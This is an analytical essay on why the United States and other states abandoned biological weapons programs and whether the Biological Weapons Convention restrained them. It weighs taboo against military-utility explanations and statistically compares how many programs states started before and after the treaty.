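Britain wound down its offensive work in the late 1950s, more than a decade before it proposed a treaty. Cross and Klotz write that Britain, like the United States, abandoned its program after examining how useful the weapons were. Canada had worked closely with both countries on biological warfare. In March 1970 it told the disarmament conference in Geneva that it had no biological weapons and would not develop or acquire any.

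The end of the French program is harder to date, because France made no announcement like Nixon's. The program's post-war work appears to have faded during the 1960s, while France was building a nuclear force. In June 1972 France banned biological weapons by national law, but it objected to the BWC's lack of verification and did not join until 1984.

On the dates available, all four of these governments had apparently stopped before April 1972, so the BWC cannot have caused them to stop. An expected treaty might still have influenced the American decision, because the British draft was already under discussion in 1969. But the papers suggest that the United States mostly fitted its position on the treaty to its decision about its own program. Philip Farley, a senior arms control official, told the November meeting that the government had to "decide the security requirements first". Kissinger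 advised Nixon that the United States could support the British draft if it kept only defensive research, and would otherwise have to oppose the draft or seek major changes.

### Bentley's case that revulsion shaped the choice

Michelle Bentley thinks revulsion played a much larger part in these decisions. In her book *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, which she summarises in a War on the Rocks essay of the same name, she uses American archives to argue that the taboo was a decisive factor in policy on the Geneva Protocol and the BWC. She thinks explanations based on the weapons' poor utility or fear of retaliation overlook how strongly people react to disease as a weapon. Disease invades the body, stays with victims when they flee, and may spread to people nobody meant to attack.

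Bentley also argues that the negotiators deliberately wrote an existing taboo into law. The BWC's preamble describes the use of biological weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, said that approving the treaty would get the taboo "on the books".

Leonard's remark is good evidence about the treaty's purpose and supports the view that the BWC codified a long-standing norm. It is weaker evidence about why the United States disarmed, because Leonard was explaining American approval of a treaty that came after Nixon had renounced the weapons.

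### Whether moral language was a reason or a justification

One test is to compare what officials said in public and in private. Nixon said publicly that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". In private he called the subject "unpleasant", but the discussion that followed was about deterrence, incubation times, cost and publicity. Laird came closest to a moral judgement when he told Kissinger by telephone, on the eve of the meeting, that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". But he was complaining that the options paper had neglected public affairs, so he may have meant that the weapons were morally indefensible, or only that he could not defend them to Congress.

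Some of the language in the records fits the military and moral explanations equally well. Nixon justified his decision by citing the weapons' "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A general could object to an uncontrollable weapon because he can't plan around it, and a moralist because it kills indiscriminately. Close reading can't separate the two objections, because both rest on the same fact.

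American officials in 1969 did not take a ban on possessing biological weapons for granted. They listed reasons for and against keeping the weapons, and some thought that spreading a disabling illness could be humane. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of internalised norms implies that officials might never mention a standard they took for granted, but that would not explain any silence about a norm in the 1969 records. Under the strict definition of a taboo, in which people never weigh the forbidden option, the American government had no taboo on owning biological weapons.

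The agencies agreed more firmly about use, and all accepted that the United States should not be the first to use lethal biological weapons. At the toxin meeting, Kissinger recalled that officials had judged these weapons useful for attack but less useful for retaliation, because they took so long to work. A government that ruled out using them first could use them only to retaliate, for which they were less suited. The norm against use may therefore have removed much of the military value that, according to the utility explanation, the weapons never had.

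This is probably the best case for Bentley's argument in the American papers, but officials also opposed first use for practical reasons, including the risk of escalation. The rule against first use had not always been firm, either. Revulsion did not stop President Eisenhower from changing policy in the 1950s so that the government could consider using chemical and biological weapons in a general war, with presidential approval.

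### What the treaty changed after governments had disarmed

By the time the BWC took effect, the United States had already dismantled much of its program. In July 1970 Laird planned to cut biological research spending by half, to about $10 million a year, and to transfer the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and the production plant at Pine Bluff to the health department. But all this rested on presidential orders, which a later president could reverse, and the treaty made such reversals harder for governments.

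After Nixon ordered the destruction of the military's biological stocks, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a small collection of toxins and disease agents, which shows how little an order could achieve by itself. The CIA had worked with Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970 and had stockpiled biological agents for assassinating foreign leaders, above all Fidel Castro of Cuba. The Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, known as the Church Committee, held public hearings on the collection in September 1975.

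Richard Helms, who had directed the CIA at the time and had briefed the November 1969 meeting, told the senators that he had known about Nixon's decision. Thomas Karamessines, the former head of the agency's secret operations, said he had understood that a small amount might remain with its technical division. So a few officials had kept forbidden material for more than five years in a country with a free press and an elected legislature.

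Keeping the stock violated Nixon's orders, but whether it also violated the BWC is less clear, because the hearings fell within the nine months that the treaty gave parties to destroy their stocks. Congress exposed the material publicly, and a closed state has no equivalent body to do so.

Wampler suggests that such revelations helped motivate the Soviet program by feeding suspicion that the United States had never really stopped. The hearings may have reinforced that suspicion, but the Soviet Union had begun expanding its program before 1975, so they cannot have started that expansion.

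Criminal laws came next, some of them slowly. Britain made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Act 1974, a year before the treaty took effect. The United States had no comparable federal law until the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which the President signed in 1990. That law was written partly to carry out the BWC, which is fairly direct evidence that the treaty changed domestic institutions. An official who hid a stock in 1970 was disobeying a president, but after 1990 he could also be imprisoned for life. No public case shows that these laws have ever stopped an official who wanted to restart a program.

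### The dispute over American biodefence in 2001

The next serious argument was over the defensive work that the treaty permits. On 4 September 2001, weeks after the United States rejected the verification protocol, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of The New York Times reported on secret biological projects under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. According to Wampler, these included a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier form of anthrax, and some people in the government worried that the work might violate the BWC. The reporters also described a CIA test of a replica of a Soviet germ bomb.

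The government maintained that the work was defensive and therefore lawful, arguing that nobody can prepare a vaccine or a detector without knowing what an attacker might use. But the BWC includes an exception for protective purposes only in its clause on agents, not in its clause on weapons and means of delivery. The disagreement over the replica was therefore about whether copying an enemy's weapon to study it counts as making a weapon "for hostile purposes". Critics thought a government should not settle this in its own favour and in secret.

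American officials had foreseen the difficulty of separating defensive from offensive research. The 1969 options paper recorded agreement that even a purely defensive program would need some offensive research. Nixon's order, reprinted by Mauroni, allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that were relevant to defence. McRae went further at the toxin meeting and said defensive work could include everything short of engineering development. In July 1970, Kissinger's staff were still unsure whether the country needed secret biological research at all.

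In the 2001 case, the treaty affected how officials argued, since they had to ask whether a project was legal as well as whether it was useful. It is much less clear that the treaty limited what they did. Washington probably would not have accepted the same explanation if Moscow had been caught with a secret replica of an American germ bomb.

### What government records cannot show

Even the American record has gaps. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Note on Sources* explains that some of the published papers are extracts from documents that remain classified. The minutes are condensed notes, not transcripts, and Nixon made his final choices without the note-taker present.

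A larger problem is that the governments that have opened their files, those of the United States, Britain, France and Canada, either had nuclear weapons or had allies with them. They could easily conclude that biological weapons added nothing, but a poorer state without a nuclear ally might have reasoned quite differently. Cross and Klotz describe information on how leaders think about the usefulness of biological weapons as nearly non-existent, though Britain and the United States are partly exceptions. Intelligence on other states does not fill the gap. In notes for the November 1969 meeting, Helms planned to admit that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited".

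Archives also hold better records of programs that ended than of programs that never began. If the BWC mainly discouraged governments from starting programs, an official might never have written a proposal, or a minister might have quietly refused a budget request. Historians have little chance of finding evidence of either, especially in a state that keeps its files closed.

South Africa shows that even a frank internal assessment may be a poor guide to what a government later does. Jean de Villiers, a government defence scientist, wrote in 1977 that biological warfare was "of no advantage to South Africa". The country had ratified the BWC two years earlier, so its assessment and its legal duty both favoured restraint. But in 1981 it began a biological weapons program, mainly to equip covert units for assassinations. De Villiers had called biological warfare highly unlikely except in "severely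 limited and clandestine situations", the kind of use the government now had in mind.

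## Evidence on whether biological weapons were useful

De Villiers thought biological weapons were useless to South Africa in an ordinary war, though he allowed that they might be useful in a clandestine operation. The utility explanation holds only if they were also useless in ordinary war to most other governments. If they were worth having, the ban becomes a more likely reason that states went without them.

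### The argument from low utility

In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Glenn Cross, a former American intelligence official, and Seth Carus, a historian of biological warfare, argue in detail that states avoided biological weapons mainly because they have little military or strategic use. They think advances in biology are highly unlikely to lead states to compete in building the weapons, because new science has not changed the reasons states avoided them.

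They infer this mostly from behaviour. Governments that valued the weapons should have used them in some of the past century's wars, and almost none did. Low utility then explains the norm as well, since states readily sign away weapons that look useless or nearly so, especially if signing earns them diplomatic credit. Cross and Carus say that limited utility "almost certainly outweighs" a taboo as the explanation for the lack of programs. (Bentley, whom they name as their opponent, had already objected in War on the Rocks that explanations of this kind ignore the taboo's power.)

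They also write that the norms against developing and possessing biological weapons have arguably come under growing challenge, yet the number of state programs has not risen. If the norms had been holding back governments that wanted the weapons, some of those governments should have started programs as the norms weakened.

I doubt that either argument can settle much alone.

A strong taboo would also keep states from using biological weapons, so non-use alone does not show that the weapons are useless. Nobody takes the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 as proof that nuclear weapons are useless. But nuclear weapons deter without being fired, so the comparison holds only if biological weapons could also deter, which Cross and Carus deny.

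The test works only if the norms weakened, and Cross and Carus conclude in the same article that they "so far remain intact". A modest weakening would also change few states' behavior. For example, if governments comply as long as their gain from a program, B, is below 4, and a weaker norm lowers that threshold to 3.5, only governments with a B between 3.5 and 4 change course, and there may be none. A government that did start a small program might also go undetected, since Cross and Carus believe that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect one.

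Their position is less one-sided than the dispute with Bentley suggests. They name the "unusual degree of opprobrium" attached to biological weapons as the other main reason states have gone without them, and they say governments weigh the political damage of breaking the norm. They also think that the almost universal wish to hide these programs shows that norms influence how governments see the weapons. So the disagreement is about how much the norm matters, and evidence about how well the weapons work bears directly on it.

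### What the weapons achieved in war

There are few known cases of biological warfare. In *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, Carus (2017) identifies German sabotage in the First World War as the first organised campaign by a state. Japan's use in China was the most extensive, and almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese people, mostly civilians, killed in those attacks. The known uses since 1945 were no more sophisticated than Germany's. Cross and Carus add that the small incidents produced few results or none.

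Japan's attacks show that biological weapons could kill many people, but the attacks did not win Japan the war in China. The weapons also endangered the attacker. In 1942, Japanese troops reportedly fell ill in areas their own side had contaminated. Cross (2021), in *Biological Weapons in the ‘Shadow War’*, points out that Japan was fighting an enemy that outnumbered it and could not retaliate in kind. Few governments since have faced such an enemy and been willing to use biological weapons against it.

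Still, these cases are a poor sample because the weapons were crude. Carus writes that only the United States and the Soviet Union developed highly sophisticated ways of spreading disease, and neither is known to have used them in war. The record may also omit successful covert attacks, because they can look like natural illness. Cross and Carus note that most known covert uses came to light through disclosures years later.

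### What the trials led officials to believe

The best biological weapons were never used in combat, so the main evidence about them comes from trials. The United States and Britain both ran large trials in the 1950s and 1960s, and much about the American results remains unclear. Hoffman (2010), a Washington Post journalist, recalls in *nixon decision of 1969*, an email to Matthew Meselson, that Meselson had told him nobody had released a proper account of the 1960s tests in the Pacific. Meselson had also told him that two versions of the results were circulating, one of which was that the tests had succeeded.

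In *Issues in Science and Technology*, a reviewer of Ed Regis's history treats the success as settled and calls Nixon's public objection that the weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable "demonstrably false". In *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004), the American political scientist Gregory Koblentz similarly cites the US Army's tests as proof that covert biological attacks would be easy to carry out.

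British trials also persuaded defence scientists that their country was vulnerable to a covert biological attack. But Britain was by then giving up its offensive work, and officials used the finding to justify research on detection and protection rather than a return to weapons work.

In October 1969 the National Security Council staff prepared a summary for the officials reviewing the policy, since published by the State Department Office of the Historian. The staff accepted that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but found that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their reasons included the uncertainty and delay that officials would raise with Nixon the next month, and they added that the weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.

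The staff judged incapacitating weapons only slightly more favorably, saying they would give a significant advantage only to a country that used them first against an unprepared and undefended enemy that could not escalate. The example in the summary is "third world" countries. China in the 1940s also fits the description fairly well.

The trials and the sceptical view are easier to reconcile than the review of Regis implies. A trial can show that an agent spreads over a wide area, but not what a general would gain by making people ill days later, in unpredictable numbers, when he already had other ways to attack them. Nixon may have exaggerated how uncontrollable the weapons were, but his staff could still have been right that the United States had no good use for them.

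### Why the Soviet program is hard to explain away

The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but reached the opposite decision. Cross and Carus describe a program that employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and is believed to have produced effective munitions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any nuclear power would consider biological weapons redundant. Koblentz uses the Soviet program to argue against what he calls the myth of no military utility. He traces the myth to the American renunciation and argues that a judgement about what the United States needed in 1969 does not apply to everyone else.

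Cross and Carus reply, in effect, that governments can spend heavily on weapons without having a clear use for them. They note that scientific advisers, such as Paul Fildes in Britain and Wouter Basson in South Africa, were often decisive in starting programs. These advisers knew that disease could in theory become a weapon but had only vague ideas of how an army would use it, and in some programs people looked for a military purpose only after work had begun. In the Soviet case, Cross and Carus stress internal politics, bureaucracy and the perception of threats. They add that so little is known about Soviet doctrine that the armed forces may never have worked out how to use the weapons on a battlefield.

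Koblentz disagrees about the doctrine. He lists the Soviet Union with the United States and Iraq as countries that planned for the use of biological weapons in a military campaign. His source for the Soviet plans is an interview with Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program who defected in 1992. Alibek was in a position to know a good deal, but one defector's testimony is weak evidence of how the Soviet army meant to fight.

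Six decades of spending is good evidence that powerful people in Moscow thought the weapons were worthwhile, but weaker evidence that they were right or that anyone at the top regularly asked whether they were. Koblentz quotes Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, who thought that the leaders "probably did not know everything" about the program. But the utility explanation concerns what governments believed, so the Soviet leadership's apparent belief in the weapons is an exception to it, even if that belief was poorly reasoned.

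### Battlefield, deterrent and covert uses

Koblentz argues that the usefulness of biological weapons depends on the task. He thinks they are of little use on the front line except in static fighting, because their effects are delayed and depend on the weather. He sees more value in using them against bases and supply lines behind the front, where delay matters less. He also thinks they could be useful in a long campaign against an enemy's population or agriculture.

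He admits that no modern war has tested any of this, so his conclusions rest on the weapons' characteristics and on what past programs built and planned. He lists the familiar drawbacks, including danger to friendly troops and lasting contamination, but believes careful planning could compensate for most of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing in Paxton's collection, is more doubtful. She counts unpredictability in use among the main barriers to these weapons, even for a state that has made them. Cross argues that advanced conventional weapons are now so destructive that countries probably no longer see a use for biological ones in large offensives.

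The most frightening biological weapons may be the hardest to use. In the same collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that pathogens enhanced to cause pandemics have no value for attack or deterrence because nobody could control where they spread. Cross and Carus expect that the experience of COVID-19 has made large releases of contagious disease even less attractive.

Koblentz agrees with the sceptics that biological weapons are poor deterrents. A deterrent has to threaten damage that the enemy considers certain and unacceptable, but the effects of a biological attack are uncertain, and defences such as vaccines and masks make them harder to predict. The weapons also rely on surprise, so a government that revealed enough about its arsenal to deter an enemy would also help that enemy prepare.

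During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq held back missiles with chemical and biological warheads, which commanders had authority to launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. The United States and Israel learned of this arrangement only in 1995, when Iraqi officials revealed it, so it can't have deterred either of them. In the late 1960s, North Korea reportedly acted aggressively because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response, but the United States did not know about them.

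Some scholars rate the deterrent value higher. Koblentz mainly disputes Susan Martin's 2002 argument that biological weapons would let even small states deter threats from major powers, and would change world politics more than nuclear weapons because they were easier to get. Nothing in the two decades since has supported her prediction. No state has openly claimed a biological deterrent, although the ban gives any state that has one a reason to hide it.

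The case that biological weapons were useless is weakest for covert use. Cross and Carus report that most programs after the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination, and that Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas. A delayed effect gives an assassin time to leave before the victim falls ill, and an illness that might be natural makes it hard to accuse anyone. But security services have limited demand for such weapons, because they need very little material and can choose other poisons. According to Cross and Carus, the killers almost always preferred toxins to infectious disease.

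The utility explanation therefore fits deterrence best, the battlefield reasonably well and secret killing badly. Even its account of the battlefield needs qualifying, because Koblentz expects the weapons' value to depend on a state's ambitions. He thinks they appeal mainly to governments that want to overturn the existing order by force. A government content with its position has allies and a reputation to lose, and would hesitate to use an outlawed weapon even against an invader. For such a government, the weapon is useless partly because other states condemn it.

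### How a ban could make a weapon less useful

The main difficulty with treating utility and the norm as rival explanations for restraint is that armies make weapons useful through years of testing, training and writing doctrine, and a ban interferes with all of that.

Koblentz contrasts biological weapons with nuclear weapons. Experts could tell a commander what a nuclear bomb would do because they understood the physics and had set off many of them. Biological weapons have no comparable operational record, and nobody can simulate their effects realistically without experimenting on people on a huge scale. Open trials like the American ones reduce that uncertainty but can't remove it, and a state that has to hide its program can't easily run them. Cross notes that biological work typically becomes visible to outsiders when it reaches large-scale weapons production, dissemination tests and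 military training, and that the early stages are much harder to detect. A cautious violator would therefore stop before those later stages, which are needed to turn a laboratory product into something an army can use.

A numerical example shows why this confuses the evidence. Suppose a biological weapon is worth 5 to a government that can test it and train with it openly, but only 0.5 if the government must hide it. Before the treaty, the government builds the weapon. After the treaty, an official assesses what a hidden program could deliver, honestly writes that the weapon has little military value, and recommends against it. A historian who later finds the memo will classify this state as a case of low utility, even though the ban caused the decision.

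Cross and Carus call biological weapons a poor deterrent partly because the BWC and the norm against the weapons make it untenable for a state to announce having them. Koblentz's points about uncertainty and surprise would apply without any treaty, but he also says that the BWC made secrecy more important by making discovery more politically damaging.

Secrecy can also distort a government's view of its own weapon. Koblentz describes how South Africa's oversight committee approved projects its members did not understand, while the program's managers misled two presidents about it. Misled leaders might underrate a weapon that works or overrate one that doesn't. In the second case, the ban would make a useless weapon look better.

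Banning biological weapons may even increase interest in them. Koblentz observes that the Soviet Union began new biological efforts after both the Geneva Protocol and the BWC, and suggests that these agreements may have partly inspired Soviet and Japanese interest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a later example in which public warnings had this effect. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention" to these weapons by repeatedly saying how easily people could make them.

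### What the order of events supports

The BWC can explain at most part of the low utility of biological weapons, because some of the evidence predates the treaty. American officials judged the weapons to be of little use in 1969, after about 25 years in which the program had been lawful. By then the United States had run trials, built a production plant and issued an army field manual on using the weapons. If open development were enough to make biological weapons valuable to a nuclear superpower, it should have done so there. According to Cross and Carus, most programs since the early twentieth century have also been small, with fewer than a hundred staff and no effective weapons. Some of these programs predate 1972, so a ban on possession can't be the only cause of this pattern.

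The older norm might have had some of the same effect earlier. Nixon recalled that when he sat on the National Security Council in the 1950s, the government's biological and chemical capabilities "were really considered taboo" as a subject. In 1966 a British Foreign Office study said that nobody could much blame a responsible government for "procuring the weapons but keeping them dark". So governments already faced some of the disadvantages of secrecy before possession became illegal. But embarrassment did not prevent the American trials. The 1969 summary also lists political disadvantages separately from its military objections, which would have applied even if nobody had disapproved of the weapons.

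The Soviet program only partly fits the argument. It operated under the ban for years and apparently still produced working munitions, so hiding the program did not stop the engineering. Evidence of a doctrine for using the weapons is sparse, which could be because secrecy kept them apart from the ordinary army or because the documents are in a closed archive.

For the United States, then, biological weapons had low utility before the treaty, and largely for other reasons. The same is probably true of Britain and France, which also came to rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The argument that the ban itself lowered utility is more plausible for states without nuclear weapons, since none of them has spent decades openly developing a biological arsenal and then judged the result. The argument also becomes stronger with time. In 1975 a government could still draw on recent experience with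 these weapons, but no state party can now lawfully test one, so an official assessing the military value of a modern version would have to rely largely on trials more than fifty years old.

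## Counts of weapons programs before and after the treaty

If the BWC restrained governments, fewer of them should have started biological weapons programs after 1972 than before. Several researchers have counted the programs, but they disagree on how many states had one and even on when the number peaked.

### Four counts and their methods

Seth Carus surveyed the open literature on the past century and found 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons program. He counted no active programs in 1920 and possibly as many as eight in 1990. A researcher who wanted firmer evidence would drop some of these states.

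Cross and Carus later reached a similar total, about two dozen states since 1900. But they estimate a different peak, with ten programs active at once in the late 1970s, a few years after the treaty took effect. Part of their evidence is unpublished, and they do not list the ten programs, so other researchers can't easily check the figure.

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang published a dataset in 2014 to test whether states treat chemical and biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. They recorded whether each country was pursuing or possessed biological weapons in each year from 1945 to 2000. They found that 16 countries had pursued them and 11 had possessed them.

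Poor Toulabi (2021), in his Amsterdam doctoral thesis *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, traced each claim in Horowitz and Narang's list back to its original source as far as he could. He added new material and gave open sources priority over government claims that nobody could independently confirm. For 1946 to 2010, he found 10 states that pursued biological weapons and 6 that possessed them. Some states are counted in both groups, and the figures include some American, Soviet and British activity from before 1946. His table lists 11 states that had a program at some point, compared with 21 in Horowitz and Narang's. He could not determine whether China had a program.

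| Count | Period | Total | Most programs active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | Past century | 23 states, including possible cases | Possibly 8, in 1990 |
| Cross and Carus | Since 1900 | About two dozen states | 10, in the late 1970s |
| Horowitz and Narang | 1945–2000 | 16 pursuers, 11 possessors | Not compared here |
| Poor Toulabi | 1946–2010 | 10 pursuers, 6 possessors | 7, in 1964–1967 (worked out from his dates) |

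By Poor Toulabi's dates, the number of active programs peaked at seven in the mid-1960s, before the treaty. It was down to four in 1973, after France, Canada and the United States had stopped, but rose to six in 1976. It was six again from 1985 to 1991 and returned to four in 1994. So even the most sceptical of these counts shows no lasting decline during the treaty's first fifteen years. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programs largely to changes of regime.

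American officials described a much steeper rise. In the late 1980s they commonly said that the number of countries that had or were seeking biological weapons had grown from about four when the treaty was signed to about ten. Poor Toulabi's dates agree with the first figure but give only six for 1989. The source of the official figures matters because critics of the treaty could use them to argue that it had failed.

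### How accusations became data

Many publications on biological weapons programs rely on the same few original sources, often government statements, so ten citations could all trace back to one official's remark. Poor Toulabi found that authors cited one another's allegations until readers took them for established facts.

He removed nine of the states that Horowitz and Narang had counted as pursuing biological weapons: Algeria, Bulgaria, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and Vietnam. In their data, all nine programs began after 1972, and those of Bulgaria, Cuba, Laos, Libya and Vietnam all began in 1988. It is unlikely that five states decided to pursue biological weapons in the same year, and the date looks more like the year somebody accused them.

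The accusation against Libya is the most clearly false of the nine. Western governments had long suspected Libya of having a biological weapons program. After its leaders gave up their nuclear and chemical programs in 2003, British and American experts inspected the country and found that it had no biological program. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the same year and found no active biological program, because Iraq had ended its work about a decade earlier.

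Poor Toulabi's coding of other, less clear cases is open to question. He codes Egypt as pursuing biological weapons from 1958 on, mainly because of what two presidents said. Gamal Abdel Nasser told an American official in the early 1960s that Egypt had two biological warfare installations, and Anwar Sadat said in 1972 that Egypt had "the instruments of biological warfare in the refrigerator". Neither remark shows that Egypt had built a weapon, and Poor Toulabi calls the coding uncertain. Yet he codes Iran as having no program, although Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then acting commander of its armed forces, reportedly called in 1988 for the country to equip itself for both offensive and defensive use of bacteriological weapons. Another researcher could reasonably count both countries or neither.

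### A worked comparison of starting rates

Counting new programs is a better test of the treaty than counting active ones, since a program that began in 1935 says little about decisions made after 1972. Poor Toulabi's table has four starts between 1946 and 1971: France and Israel in 1948, Egypt in 1958 and North Korea in 1964. There are also four between 1973 and 2010: Iraq in 1974, Rhodesia in 1976, South Africa in 1981, and Iraq again in 1985 after it had abandoned its first attempt. (The comparison leaves out 1972, the year the treaty opened for signature.)

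The earlier period lasted 26 years and the later one 38, so the rates are

4 ÷ 26 = 0.15 starts a year before the treaty, and

4 ÷ 38 = 0.11 starts a year after it.

That is a drop of about a third, but a drop this large would be quite ordinary even if the treaty had no effect. If programs started at random at a steady rate throughout, each of the eight starts would have had a 38 in 64 chance, or 59 per cent, of coming in the later period. The probability of four or fewer doing so would be 42 per cent.

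A standard 95 per cent interval for the later rate of new programs runs from about one-eighth to nearly four times the earlier rate. Eight events are too few to rule out that the treaty prevented most new programs, or that new programs became more common after it.

Small changes to the data also change the result:

| Choice | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 4 in 26 years (0.15 a year) | 4 in 38 years (0.11) |
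| Leave out Egypt | 3 in 26 years (0.12) | 4 in 38 years (0.11) |
| Divide at the start of 1975, the year the treaty took effect | 5 in 29 years (0.17) | 3 in 36 years (0.08) |
| Add two later programs that nobody has discovered | 4 in 26 years (0.15) | 6 in 38 years (0.16) |
| Use Horowitz and Narang's dates, to 2000 | 2 in 26 years (0.08) | 12 in 28 years (0.43) |

The fall in the rate almost disappears if Egypt is excluded, and it is about a half if the dividing line is moved to 1975. Using Horowitz and Narang's dates, the rate rises more than fivefold, mostly because of the nine accusations that Poor Toulabi rejected.

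The case for a real decline is stronger because the number of states grew. The UN had 55 members at the end of 1946 and 192 in 2010, so far more governments could have started a program in the later period. Assuming, as a rough guess, an average of 100 states in the earlier period and 170 in the later one, the rate per state fell by about 60 per cent. A result like this would still occur about 17 per cent of the time if the treaty had no effect.

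Poor Toulabi records no new program after 1985. If starts were equally likely in every year from 1946 to 2010, the chance that all eight would fall by 1985 is about 2 per cent. That figure overstates the evidence for a decline, because unusual gaps are easy to find when looking for them after the fact, and recent programs have had the least time to come to light. If the decline is real, it began a decade after the treaty took effect. A norm that slowly gained strength could explain the delay, as could the end of the Cold War.

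### Which states started programs after 1972

The three states that started programs after 1972 differed in their relationship to the treaty. South Africa was a full party when it began its program. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, so it was only a signatory during both of its attempts. Rhodesia did not belong to the treaty. Its white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965, and other states did not recognise it.

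There was one violation by a full party in 38 years, although most of the world's states had joined by the end of the period. This could be because states that wanted biological weapons were less likely to join, rather than because the treaty restrained its members. Of the four states with programs in 1973 by Poor Toulabi's dates, Egypt and Israel never became parties.

The other two were the Soviet Union, which ratified the treaty in 1975, and North Korea, which acceded in 1987. Poor Toulabi codes both programs as continuing beyond 2010. So none of the four states gave up a program in order to join, which gives little support for the idea that the treaty drew in states with active programs and disarmed them.

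The Canadian case comes closest to showing that the ban influenced a decision to stop, although Canada ended its offensive work in 1969, before there was a treaty. Nixon's renunciation was a major reason, because Canadian research depended heavily on the American program. According to Poor Toulabi, the Canadian government also considered the growing international support for a ban and worried about being associated with American work.

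### Treaty membership in the statistics

A regression can compare members with non-members while allowing for other differences, such as wealth, alliances and domestic unrest. Horowitz and Narang used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country without a program will start one in a given year. Poor Toulabi ran the same model with his own data on weapons programs and found that parties to the BWC had about 79 per cent less risk of starting to pursue biological weapons than other states, a statistically significant difference.

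This is the strongest statistical result in the treaty's favour, but it depends on which data Poor Toulabi used. When he used the figures Horowitz and Narang had entered into their model, membership was associated with only a 6 per cent lower risk. He noticed that these figures differed from the tables in their published article. When he used the tables instead, the risk was 21 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

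The model covers nearly 6,000 country-years (one country in one year), but programs started in only a handful of them, and South Africa was the only full party to start one. A second violation by a party would have made membership look much less protective. Conclusions drawn from so few events may not hold, as Poor Toulabi himself warns.

The comparison also can't show why members were less likely to start programs. The model controls for several differences between countries, but not for how much each government wanted the weapon before it joined, so it can't rule out screening, in which governments that had little interest in the weapon were more likely to join. No country could be a member before 1972, so part of the gap between members and non-members may come from comparing later decades with earlier ones.

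This model counts only decisions to start a biological weapons program. The Soviet Union already had biological weapons when the data begin, so its decision to keep and expand an illegal program after ratifying does not count against the treaty in the model's results.

### Combinations of conditions

Poor Toulabi also used qualitative comparative analysis, because he doubted that any single cause explains why states start or stop weapons programs. A researcher first records whether certain conditions held for each country when it made its decision, such as having a hostile neighbour with the same weapon, facing unrest at home, or having joined the treaty. A computer program then searches for the simplest combinations of conditions that consistently go with one outcome and not its opposite. Different combinations can lead to the same outcome, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that Israel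 in 1948 and South Africa in 1981 had the same motive.

For biological weapons, treaty membership appears in the results for only one kind of decision:

| Decision | Conditions in the results | Role of the BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Start pursuit (7 cases) | A rival with biological weapons and little unrest at home; or high unrest, no such rival and no change of regime | None |
| End pursuit (5 cases) | Four combinations involving regime change, nuclear weapons or allies, rivals and unrest | None |
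| Start possession (3 cases) | Combinations involving stronger rivals, nuclear weapons or domestic unrest | None |
| End possession (2 cases) | Nuclear weapons plus signature of the BWC (United States); ratification plus a change of regime or no stronger rivals (South Africa) | In every combination |

Poor Toulabi concludes that the BWC played a role in both cases where a state gave up its biological weapons. The details of those cases make this less persuasive. The United States had decided to give up its weapons by early 1970, and the treaty counts as a factor because Poor Toulabi dates the end of possession to 1972, when the stocks had all been destroyed. He acknowledges this problem and says the prospect of a ban was one influence on the earlier decision.

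South Africa started its program after joining the treaty, so ratification alone did not prevent it. The program ended as white minority rule was ending, and the outgoing government did not want its successors to have the weapons. The United States and its allies were also pressing it to stop. The treaty probably helped the president's office and the foreign ministry by giving them a standard to enforce against the military, but only after civilians had gained control of the program.

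With two cases and three conditions, this kind of analysis will almost always find some combination that fits, and Poor Toulabi advises caution about the results for possession. The method also produced at least one explanation that he rejects. It linked the end of Iraq's first program in 1978 to high domestic unrest and the absence of a nuclear-armed rival, but the program actually ended because it was poorly managed and was not making progress.

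In the regression, BWC members had a much lower risk of starting a program, but the BWC does not appear in the configurational analysis's results for starting one. The findings can differ because the regression includes all the countries that never had a program, while the configurational analysis includes only countries that started or stopped one. A government that considered biological weapons in 1980 and dropped the idea because of the treaty would not be in the configurational analysis. That analysis therefore can't test the norm explanation's most important claim, that the ban kept states from starting programs.

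Poor Toulabi writes that the treaty's adoption and entry into force did not directly lead any state to stop pursuing or possessing biological weapons, but he thinks it plausible that the treaty codified a norm that helped keep other states from starting programs.

### The current official list

In its April 2025 report on compliance with arms control agreements, apparently still the latest edition, the U.S. State Department (2025) lists four countries under the BWC: China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to Cross and Carus, the United States says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs, that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that China's activities raise concerns about compliance. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the concerns about China include military research on toxins and a failure to disclose details that the United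 States wants.

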